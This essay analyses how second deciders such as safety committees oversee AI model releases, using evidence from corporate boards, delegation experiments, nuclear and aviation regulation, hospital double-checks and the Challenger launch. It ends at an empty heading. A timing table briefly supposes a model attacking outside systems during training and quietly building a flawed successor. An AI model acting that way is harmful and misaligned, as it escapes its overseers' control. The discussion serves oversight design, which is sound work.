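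These are associations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A successful chief executive gives the board less reason to dismiss them and stays longer, so more directors join during their tenure. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* also reports that companies with such boards innovate more, because managers who do not fear for their jobs can attempt projects that might fail. Shareholders may welcome this, but it should concern a safety committee, because a board that makes managers comfortable with commercial risk may make them comfortable with other risks too.

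The measure is easy for an outsider to apply, since it requires only the dates when the chief executive took office and each director joined. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that the number of co-opted directors in American companies has risen since 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on corporate governance. The count should include whoever appoints the committee. It needs care where the same people sit on both the oversight body and the body it oversees, as most directors of OpenAI's controlling foundation do.

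### What happens to blame when the decision moves

Executives may also hand over a decision to avoid being seen to make it. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) describes three laboratory experiments in which a principal repeatedly had money to share with a recipient. Some principals decided how much to give, and others hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals who wanted to keep the money could hire an agent who would keep it for them, without ever having to say that this was what they wanted.

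In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who takes the blame when a choice can be delegated. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair division, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave 9 each to A and B and 1 each to two receivers. A could also pass the choice to B, who would gain as much as A from the unfair division. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

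When A made the unfair choice directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B made the same choice, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Players in A's role seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish, compared with only 17 per cent when they could not. Delegating was also the most profitable option, earning A an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for making the fair choice directly and 4.73 for making the unfair one.

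Moving the decision hardly changed the outcome, however. When receivers could punish, the division was unfair in 38 per cent of groups where A had to decide alone and 39 per cent of groups where A could delegate. By the definitions used here, this was a relocating arrangement that still benefited A. When receivers could not punish, the division was unfair in 65 per cent of groups where A had to decide alone and 80 per cent where A could delegate, but with about 35 groups on each side, that difference could easily be due to chance.

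The two experiments therefore support different parts of the worry. Selfishness increased when principals hired their agents, while blame shifted to B even when B was chosen at random. That difference in selection may explain why only Hamman and colleagues found a clear change in outcomes, though the experiments differed in other ways too. It also affects whether A deserved to escape blame. Bartling and Fischbacher found that receivers mostly punished whoever had done most to raise the probability of an unfair division. A randomly chosen B was about as likely to be unfair as A, so delegating barely raised that probability, and receivers had some reason to excuse A. That reason doesn't apply to an executive who picks a lenient committee, because that choice makes an unfair decision more likely.

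Further versions of the experiment suggest that observers do not examine delegation closely. In one, A could be fair or delegate but could not be unfair directly, so delegating was the only way to get the larger payment. Receivers still took only 1.53 points from A after an unfair result. In another, A could leave the choice to a die roll and lost 2.98 points if the result was unfair, so delegating to a die shifted less blame than delegating to a person. When groups played ten rounds, receivers did not become harsher towards those who delegated, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second.

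Bartling and Fischbacher cite a consultancy whose advertising recommends hiring an interim executive to make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent successor isn't blamed for them.

A committee could lower the loss that an AI developer's managers expect from a disaster. The managers in the earlier example weighed a gain of 2 against a loss of 20. Suppose half of that loss is blame, and a committee would absorb about 70 per cent of the blame, as in Zurich. The managers' expected loss would fall to 13, and their threshold would rise from 10 to just over 15 per cent. They would then send the committee the ten most dangerous proposals, which they used to reject themselves. Blame for a real catastrophe may not shift so easily, since courts and voters have more time to think than students in a laboratory experiment. But even a smaller shift would raise the managers' threshold,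 which is a reason to keep management answerable for every release it proposes, whoever approves it.

The blame that leaves management falls on someone else. In the experiment it fell on B. After punishment, an unfair choice was worth 5.04 points to B and a fair one 4.80. Punishment therefore almost removed the temptation to be unfair, and most Bs chose fairly. Similarly, committee members who expect to answer publicly for an approval have more to lose than members whose votes stay secret, and so have a lower threshold.

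### Separating the regulator from the promoter

Governments have tried to change a regulator's incentives by separating it from the officials who promote the industry. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission encouraged nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress then gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to another agency. The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners, and President Trump dismissed one of them in 2025.

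It is hard to find a decision that the split changed in its first four years. In 1974 the old commission had ordered some twenty reactors to stop while their owners looked for cracked pipes, and the NRC gave a similar order within weeks of opening. In March 1979 it closed five reactors because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. These orders were expensive for the owners and show that the NRC could act against the owners' interests, but its predecessor had issued orders of the same kind.

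Two weeks after the five closures, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That October, the Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the accident, reported that the NRC was too preoccupied with issuing licences to give overall safety enough priority. It found that the old promotional outlook survived in the new agency, which had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience. Many of the staff had come from the old commission and continued the same work. Congress had changed the agency's purpose but left in place most of the people and habits that determined its threshold.

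The NRC then became much stricter without another separation. It issued no new full-power licence until August 1980 and required plant owners to change equipment, control rooms and training. Carter kept the five-member commission, although the inquiry had recommended a single administrator. In the American case, the accident seems to have changed more decisions than the split did.

Japan separated nuclear regulation from promotion only after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the agency in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote the industry, which removes one reward for leniency. In 2013 the NRA introduced stricter standards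 that also applied to existing reactors.

In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, had not ruled out an active fault beneath it. This was the NRA's first refusal under the new standards. The old arrangements had allowed the reactor to run until 2011, although the company had accepted in 2008 that another fault close to it was active.

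Fukushima could account for much of this on its own. It raised the loss that any regulator would expect from a mistake, and it made idle reactors politically acceptable. The eighteen months between the disaster and the reform give some idea of its effect without a split. The old agency became more suspicious but did not prevent restarts. In April 2012 experts working for the agency warned that the ground under Tsuruga 2 might move, but that summer the government restarted two reactors at Ohi after a review that relied heavily on computer simulations.

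The separation probably did more to make the caution last. By 2024 the Japanese government wanted more nuclear power again, and an agency inside the economy ministry would have had to go against its own minister's policy to refuse Tsuruga 2. The NRA did not have that problem. But its independence has not always led to refusals. In 2023 it voted four to one for new safety rules that fitted the government's plan to run some reactors for more than 60 years. The Japanese reform therefore changed at least one decision, though the disaster made a large and unmeasurable contribution. Until an accident reinforced its effect, the American split changed few decisions that anyone can identify.

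The American case is the closer precedent for an AI safeguard designed before a catastrophe has happened, which should worry anyone designing one. Legislators can require new staff, ban them from returning to the industry and put the burden of proof on the applicant before a disaster, but they seldom agree to do so until after one.

### Deciders who bear only the losses

Critics of strict regulators object that this reasoning goes too far. If officials take the blame for every disaster and get no credit for a useful product, they gain nothing from approval, so their threshold is zero and they will refuse anything that carries a risk. The public then loses the product's benefits, and nobody complains because nobody can identify the people harmed by the lack of a medicine or a power station.

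How much this matters depends on how much harm a disaster does. In the earlier example, management acting alone releases 90 models and causes an expected 1.7 disasters. If every release benefits the public equally, refusing everything is better than leaving management in charge only when a disaster does more than about 53 times as much harm as a release does good (90 ÷ 1.7). The committee with a 2 per cent threshold releases 70 models and causes an expected 0.7 disasters, so refusing everything is better than relying on the committee only when that ratio is above 100 (70 ÷ 0.7). Below those figures the objection is right, and a decider who thinks only of losses does more damage than the problem they were meant to solve. Above 100, even releases with a 1 per cent risk are bad for the public, so refusing them is not over-blocking.

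Real regulators seldom block everything. By the end of 2024, Japan's NRA had approved 17 reactors and refused one. Those figures slightly overstate its willingness to approve, because owners had scrapped many older reactors instead of paying to meet the new standards, and applications could take years. The Tsuruga 2 application took nine years, though the review stopped for part of that time because the company had altered geological records. In the United States, Congress was worried enough about over-caution that it passed a law in 2024 telling the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

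Giving the decider a share in the company's profits would fix over-blocking but bring back the original conflict of interest. It is safer to tie the decider's incentives to the public's benefit, for instance through a legal duty to weigh what the public would lose from a refusal and to publish the reasoning. A deadline for decisions also helps, provided that a missed deadline does not count as approval.

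Another remedy is to reward accuracy, as in Gujarat. Auditors there earned their bonus for readings that matched the colleges' measurements. A bonus for each violation they found would have given them a reason to invent violations. A safety committee could be tested in a similar way. Whenever it refused a model, it could record what it expected further testing to find, and an outside laboratory could run the tests. Repeatedly predicting dangers that did not appear would count against members when their terms came up for renewal, and so would repeatedly approving models that failed. The test covers only capabilities that a laboratory can measure. It would take far too many releases to learn whether a committee that estimated a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe should have said 3 per cent.

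## Checking the information: second signatures and independent checks

A committee willing to refuse a dangerous release still has to find out which releases are dangerous. The committee in the worked example learned the true risk six times in ten. To estimate that figure for a real committee, an investigator can list the facts a decision depends on and trace each one back to the person who first measured or observed it. At every step between that person and the committee, the investigator asks whether management could have withheld the fact, selected it over less convenient ones, or framed it to look harmless. The investigator also asks whether the committee has the staff and time to check the facts itself.

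For the release of an AI model, the result might look like this.

| What the committee needs to know | Usual source | How a true answer can mislead | How the committee could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the model is | Tests by the company's safety team | The report leaves out some tests, or covers an earlier version of the model | Get a list of every test and commission one of its own |
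| Whether the protections work | The engineers who built them | The engineers tried only the attacks they expected | Hire outsiders to attack the model |
| What went wrong after the last release | Management's summary of the incident log | Staff filed serious incidents under a mild heading | Read a random sample of the original entries |
| What a delay would cost | Sales and strategy staff | The forecast presents the worst case as the likely one | Compare earlier forecasts with what happened |

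Management can hide a danger from a committee without lying, just by choosing which test results to show. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of four tests has an even chance of revealing it, independently of the others. Someone who sees all four results learns of the danger 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If management shows the committee only the most reassuring result, the committee learns of the danger only when all four tests reveal it, which happens 6 per cent of the time. Requiring the company to register its tests before running them would help the committee a lot, because a committee that knows there were four tests can ask for the other three results and treat a refusal as bad news.

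### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known second signature is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives its purpose as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical parts. Units must identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability programme, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. An alert person who could not tell a correct procedure from an incorrect one would therefore not qualify as the second person.

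In missile silos, the equipment helps enforce the two-man rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes a launch that requires two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.

The rule suits the problem of a rogue or careless individual because the second person can directly see most of what matters. It does not help with a valid order that rests on a mistake. A launch crew checks that an order is authentic but has no way to check the reasons for it. No one has to countersign the order either, since US Department of Defense policy makes the president the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm, both officers could follow the rule and still launch the missiles.

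In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command reported a Soviet attack based on data from a training exercise. Officers discovered the error within minutes because they could check the satellite and radar data directly. Their check was independent because they went back to the source. Launch crews have no such access. When Harold Hering, a major training as a launch officer, asked in 1973 how he could know that an order came from a sane president, the Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

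An AI developer could use a two-person rule to stop a single employee from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. But if management decides to release the model because of a misleading test report, having a second employee confirm that management approved the release would not reveal that the report was misleading.

### The submarine B-59

People often cite the Soviet submarine B-59 as proof that a second signature can prevent a catastrophe. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships hunting the submarine in the Atlantic dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. The United States had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but Soviet submarine officers later said it never reached them. The men on board had no reliable way to tell the signals from an attack.

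The famous account comes from Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that they would "blast them now". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Vasili Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. According to Peace News, a British pacifist newspaper, Savitsky needed both men's consent to fire. In popular retellings, Arkhipov saved the world by refusing.

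The record is weaker than that. Orlov's account of the decision mentions a consultation but no refusal. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, calls Orlov's description of the order to prepare the torpedo "controversial". In the only public statement by Arkhipov that the Archive knows of, he was unhappy with the torpedo story and described a different danger. He said that when B-59 surfaced, an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, and a shocked Savitsky might have ordered an emergency dive. Once the submarine was under water, he said, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been firing at them or only near them.

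Arkhipov played down his own role and how close Savitsky had come to firing. He may not have been a neutral witness, since he regarded the torpedo story as part of a campaign to defame Soviet commanders. Peace News compares Orlov's account with those of two other officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov. All three agree that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and then changed his mind. Peace News reasonably infers that Arkhipov probably helped to change it.

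Even if that is right, the consent rule may not deserve the credit. Peace News describes Arkhipov as Savitsky's superior, and a captain might listen to a superior whether or not the rules gave him a veto. The officers had all heard the same explosions, so if Arkhipov did disagree, he judged the same information more calmly than Savitsky. B-59 shows that a second person's judgement might matter when nobody can check the facts, but it is poor evidence that a formal veto matters.

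### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide much better evidence, because nurses give thousands of doses a week and researchers can count the errors. In an independent check, a second nurse works from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares some details beforehand, such as the drug's name, and the second may then see what she expects.

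Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, summarises a study she led at a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the children's charts. The reviewer counted any departure, except in timing, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so the totals include many slips that could have done little harm.

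| Hospital policy | Doses | Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | Errors per 100 doses without one | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 3,563 | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) |
| Double-check optional | 1,577 | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double-check, after adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patient, the nurse and the setting. The researchers found no clear difference for doses where policy required a double-check.

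Hospital policy required independent checks and included a flow chart showing each nurse's part, but only 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1 per cent, received one. Another 92.5 per cent received a primed check, and the rest an incomplete check or none. An auditor who counted only completed checks would have reported compliance of over 93 per cent. We can therefore learn little from this result about independent checks themselves, but a lot about how nurses on a busy ward can end up applying a rule that requires them.

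The researchers did not assign the checks at random, and only 231 of the doses that required a double-check went without a complete one. The interval is consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase. The better result for optional checks has more than one possible explanation. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they knew when they were unsure. Nurses who were not multitasking were also more likely to ask, and although the analysis adjusted for that, they may have been more careful in ways that the observers did not record.

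A later experiment, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026), tested independent checks directly in 41 simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair prepared medicines containing deliberate errors, sometimes with one nurse checking alone and sometimes with two checking independently. Two nurses caught 78 per cent of the errors and a single nurse caught 66 per cent. If the second nurse had been as good as a lone nurse and their mistakes had been unrelated, two would have caught about 89 per cent, so the second check delivered about half the expected gain.

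Part of the shortfall came from reduced effort. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 per cent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two. For them, adding a second checker brought no significant improvement (67 per cent of errors caught with two checkers, 73 per cent with one). Among more experienced nurses, it raised the share from 63 to 82.5 per cent. Cymek's inspectors did not reduce their effort when they went first, so the two experiments gave different results for the first checker, whose position most resembles management's. The nurses' result is more worrying because they were doing familiar professional work.

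Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks. She emphasises that individual nurses working in pairs were 10 per cent less likely to detect an error than nurses working alone, but the pairs together still caught more errors. Her practical argument is stronger. In the Sydney study, a double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, and the nurses in the experiment overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. She also cites an American intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs and had no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months.

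Other studies found similar results. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs who double-checked caught planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who did not double-check. That is a large improvement, but most pairs in both groups noticed nothing. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, two nurses had gone over the incorrect step together without recognising it as wrong. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier research and found insufficient evidence that double-checks reduce errors. Only three of the reviewed studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

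A committee that reads management's slides and then votes is making a primed check. It could make a more independent one by reading the test results and writing down its own estimate of the risk before seeing management's recommendation. This takes time and skill, as independent checks do on hospital wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists obstacles including interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Directors who sit on several boards would recognise all of them.

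### Two officials and one bribe

Unlike nurses, who want the same thing as their patients, some checkers could profit from a bad decision, and adding a second person may then make that decision more likely. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to make a decision together. They reason that a briber would then have to corrupt both.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then either keep the money and do nothing or pay 4 units to do the briber a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber and cost outsiders 24. One official decided alone in some sessions, while two had to agree in others. If the two still disagreed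 after voting twice and exchanging messages for a minute, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could stop a corrupt deal.

With one official, 25 per cent of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47 per cent succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42 per cent when they had to split it. If the two had decided independently, each as willing as a single official, about 6 per cent would have succeeded (0.25 × 0.25). Bribers also offered more when the officials had to split the bribe, an average of 4.15 units compared with about 3.2 to a single official.

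Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at working out what earned the most in the long run. Since no court will enforce a bribe, an official gains most in any single round by taking the money and doing nothing. But the players stayed together for ten rounds, and an official who returned the favour could expect more bribes. The officials' messages suggest that arguments about profit displaced concern for the people who would lose.

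*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found more corruption among groups than among individuals, in both China and Germany. The evidence is mixed, however. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two people on the briber's side had to agree instead. This made no difference when the game was played once, but reduced bribes when it was repeated.

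These games had small stakes, and nobody in Schikora's version risked prison. His two officials also shared the gain and settled their differences in private. He did not test a second official who received nothing from the bribe, who would have had much less reason to go along with it. The worry for an AI developer therefore applies to a committee whose members own shares and talk through every disagreement with management before voting. Those discussions may mainly help both sides find reasons to release the model.

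### How an extra check can backfire

Sagan gave his warning about nuclear guards after the September 2001 attacks, when officials wanted to add security forces at American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* points out that leaders have to be seen to act after a disaster, even when they are unsure what caused it, and that extra guards are the simplest response to offer. A developer that adds a committee after a scandal is under similar pressure.

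His three mechanisms (common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation) also affect how a second decider gets its information. An extra check can share the first decider's faulty tests, and it can also create a common-mode weakness of its own. An extra guard may be working for the thieves, and an outside tester who needs access to an AI model gives hackers another way to reach it. The less experienced nurses engaged in social shirking when they knew that a colleague would check after them. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking also worsened the effect of common-mode error, presumably because people who rely on each other are less likely to notice a fault that affects them all.

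Overcompensation, the false sense of protection, did not make the system backfire in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, but it helps explain the design of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA therefore has a veto, but it has never had enough engineers to examine a whole aircraft. It delegates much of the work to manufacturers, whose employees inspect and approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. While certifying the 737 MAX, the FAA handed over most of the detailed approvals to Boeing, including the safety assessment of new software called MCAS.

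MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing first designed the software for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the control surface on the tail about four times as far. MCAS used one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused it to push down the noses of two airliners repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people.

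Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable partly because it expected pilots to recognise a malfunction and correct it within about four seconds. But the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and in 2016 its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed, without knowing that MCAS now operated at low speeds.

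A congressional investigation later found that the FAA had also not been told about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not report it. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot.

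Concealment was only part of the problem. An international panel of aviation regulators found that FAA staff had received information about MCAS, but it was split among separate groups, so nobody could easily see the combined effect of the changes. An investigator tracing whether facts reached a second decider should therefore also check whether they reached someone who could put them together.

Better information would not have solved everything either. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries already had.

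In December 2020 Congress changed the rules on delegation. The FAA now has to approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and those employees can speak to the FAA directly. Managers who pressure them face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA also has to review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating approval of that feature. This last rule addresses the four-second assumption and directs the regulator's limited time to the features where a hidden error would do most harm.

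Boeing still employs the people who approve its designs. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still do so through pay and the order of layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA responded by limiting production and putting more of its own inspectors in the factory.

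Delegation has since begun to expand again. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA also renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from June 2025, so in 2026 the company's employees still approve much of its work on the government's behalf.

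There is a serious case for delegating checks to the company. Boeing's engineers understand its aircraft better than any inspector could, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated more. A regulator that repeated every calculation would need thousands more engineers and might still miss what the designers knew. But it can check a sample instead. In Gujarat, random checks covered only a fifth of the auditors' readings. The alternate weeks at Boeing could serve a similar purpose if the FAA compares the faults it finds in its weeks with those the company finds in its own.

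### Signs of dependence that an outsider can see

Outsiders rarely see what management tells a second decider, but they can often see how the second decider gets its information. The easiest thing to check is whether it has its own staff. A committee of part-time directors can read a test report, but it needs staff to repeat the test. Annual reports, budgets and job advertisements usually show whether it has such staff and who employs them. Staff lent by management are better than none, but they will go back to working for management.

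A committee's charter may specify whether the committee can question employees without a manager in the room, hire outside experts at the company's expense and see original data. If the committee needs management's permission to do these things, management can decide what it learns. Employees also need to be able to approach the committee without being asked, because directors cannot ask about a test they have never heard of. Confidentiality agreements that make no exception for the committee are a bad sign, and so is a record of dismissing people who raised concerns.

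The committee's own publications can also indicate whether it checked what management told it. If every figure in them also appears in the company's announcement, the committee has probably relied on management's briefing. It is a better sign if the committee reports who briefed it, which version of the model the tests covered and which questions remained open. The dates of the final tests and the committee's meeting show whether it had time to check anything before it voted.

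These signs expose weakness better than they prove strength. The FAA had professional staff and a legal right to Boeing's records, and it still did not understand MCAS. A small committee with no staff might get excellent information from one engineer who trusts it. An outsider with only one question could ask the committee to name an important fact it learned before management told it. A committee that has reviewed releases for several years and cannot name one has probably been relying on management's word.

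## Checking the timing: whether a refusal arrives while it can still stop something

A committee that knows the risk and wants to refuse can still act too late to prevent the harm. In the worked example, half of the committee's informed refusals came after the point of no return. To estimate that share for a real company, an investigator can list the steps in a model's life in order, then mark the point of no return for each kind of harm and the step at which the second decider can veto.

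For most models, the company starts training, tests the model (often while training continues), lets its own staff use it, releases it to selected customers and then releases it to everyone. Some companies also publish the weights, which lets anyone run the model on their own computers.

| Harm | Point of no return | When a refusal has to come | Can a veto over general release prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
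| The model attacks outside systems during training or testing | It gets into them | Before the run starts, or at the first sign of trouble | No |
| Someone steals the weights | The thief has a copy | Before training, while the company can still improve its security | No |
| The model helps build a successor with flaws that nobody notices | The company relies on the successor | Before staff use the model for AI research | No |
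| A customer uses the model for a cyberattack | The attack succeeds | Before the customer gets access | Only for customers who were not in the limited release |
| Someone uses published weights to build a weapon | Strangers download the weights | Before publication | Only if it also covers publication |

By the time a committee votes on general release, the company has already taken the risks of training, testing and internal use. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of risk in each disputed release come from those earlier steps. Even if every refusal took effect, the committee would prevent 0.6 expected disasters across the 20 models (20 × 0.03) instead of 1. It would also have no say over a model that the company never plans to release.

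The most dangerous models may be in the early steps. Business Standard, citing the news site Axios, reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about unreleased models that are far more capable than the public ones. The sources are anonymous, but any developer's newest model will spend some time inside the company before customers see it.

Moving the veto to the start of training would cover all these harms, but the committee would have to vote before there was a model to test. It could judge only the company's security, its plans for testing and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. A series of approvals, each covering the work up to the next step, avoids the choice between an early decision and an informed one. But it also blocks more of the safe models, as happens when several directors each hold a veto.

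### When the second decider is silent, divided or late

A default rule determines what happens when the second decider has not answered. Until 1962, American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug, already on sale in Europe, turned out to cause severe birth defects. Kelsey kept it off the American market, but a less stubborn reviewer could have let it through by missing a deadline. Congress then reversed the default, so a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

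The same change would help the committee in the worked example. If a release had to wait whenever the committee's answer was late, all of the committee's informed refusals would arrive in time, and it would change about 8 (20 × 0.6 × 0.7) of the 20 disputed decisions instead of 4. But if the committee is late half the time with safe models too, 35 of the 70 releases that carry a 1 per cent risk would also have to wait. A split vote can also leave the committee without an answer, and a charter that lets management decide after a tie gives the committee less power than it appears to have.

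Once a training run or an evaluation has started, it continues while the committee is silent or still arguing. A company can correct this by making each approval expire after a fixed period or as soon as something unexpected happens, so that continuing requires a new decision.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Default rules also determine who has to prove what. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing, and the engineers feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

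NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was thin. O-rings had suffered damage on the coldest earlier flight, but also on one of the warmest. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

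Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to prove it was safe. The difference matters most when evidence is weak. Suppose everyone thinks a launch has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, then learns something ten times as likely to turn up before a disaster as before a safe flight. Their estimate should rise to about 9 per cent. Someone who accepts a risk of at most 2 per cent should then refuse, even though nobody could prove the launch would fail.

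Thiokol had a veto in practice, because a NASA manager had said he would not launch against its advice, and it had about twelve hours left to use it. But there was no rule that doubt was enough to stop the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the poll used before a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. It is a good rule, but Challenger passed its poll because Thiokol had withdrawn its objection the night before. The Rogers Commission, President Reagan's inquiry into the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision had never heard of the objection.

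According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to bear the burden of proving that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how anyone would enforce this. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures. A company that measures its own models could therefore decide when the requirement applies to it.

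### Approval beforehand and recall afterwards

A government can require approval before a product goes on sale, or it can let companies sell the product and then order them to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The United States approves new aircraft and drugs in advance, but car makers there certify their own vehicles and recall them when a fault appears.

Recall does not hold up safe products, and it draws on evidence from actual use, which can reveal harms that tests missed. American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. But recall can prevent a harm only if people can notice the danger, decide what to do and withdraw the product before the harm occurs. If a car fault kills a few people a year, a recall after two years prevents most of the deaths it would eventually have caused. The regulator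 was still waiting for new software for the 737 MAX when the second aircraft crashed.

For AI models, whether a refusal comes in time depends on how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every customer within minutes, so recall works well against misuse that builds up slowly, but not against a single catastrophic attack. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

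The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes a version of the aviation system that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026. Outside testers would examine powerful models before release for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or recall models that failed. Most of this power would apply at release. OpenAI then discovered what a model can do before anyone releases it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that by 30 November Amodei also wanted developers to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally, and authorities to be able to block either.

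### The Hugging Face incident

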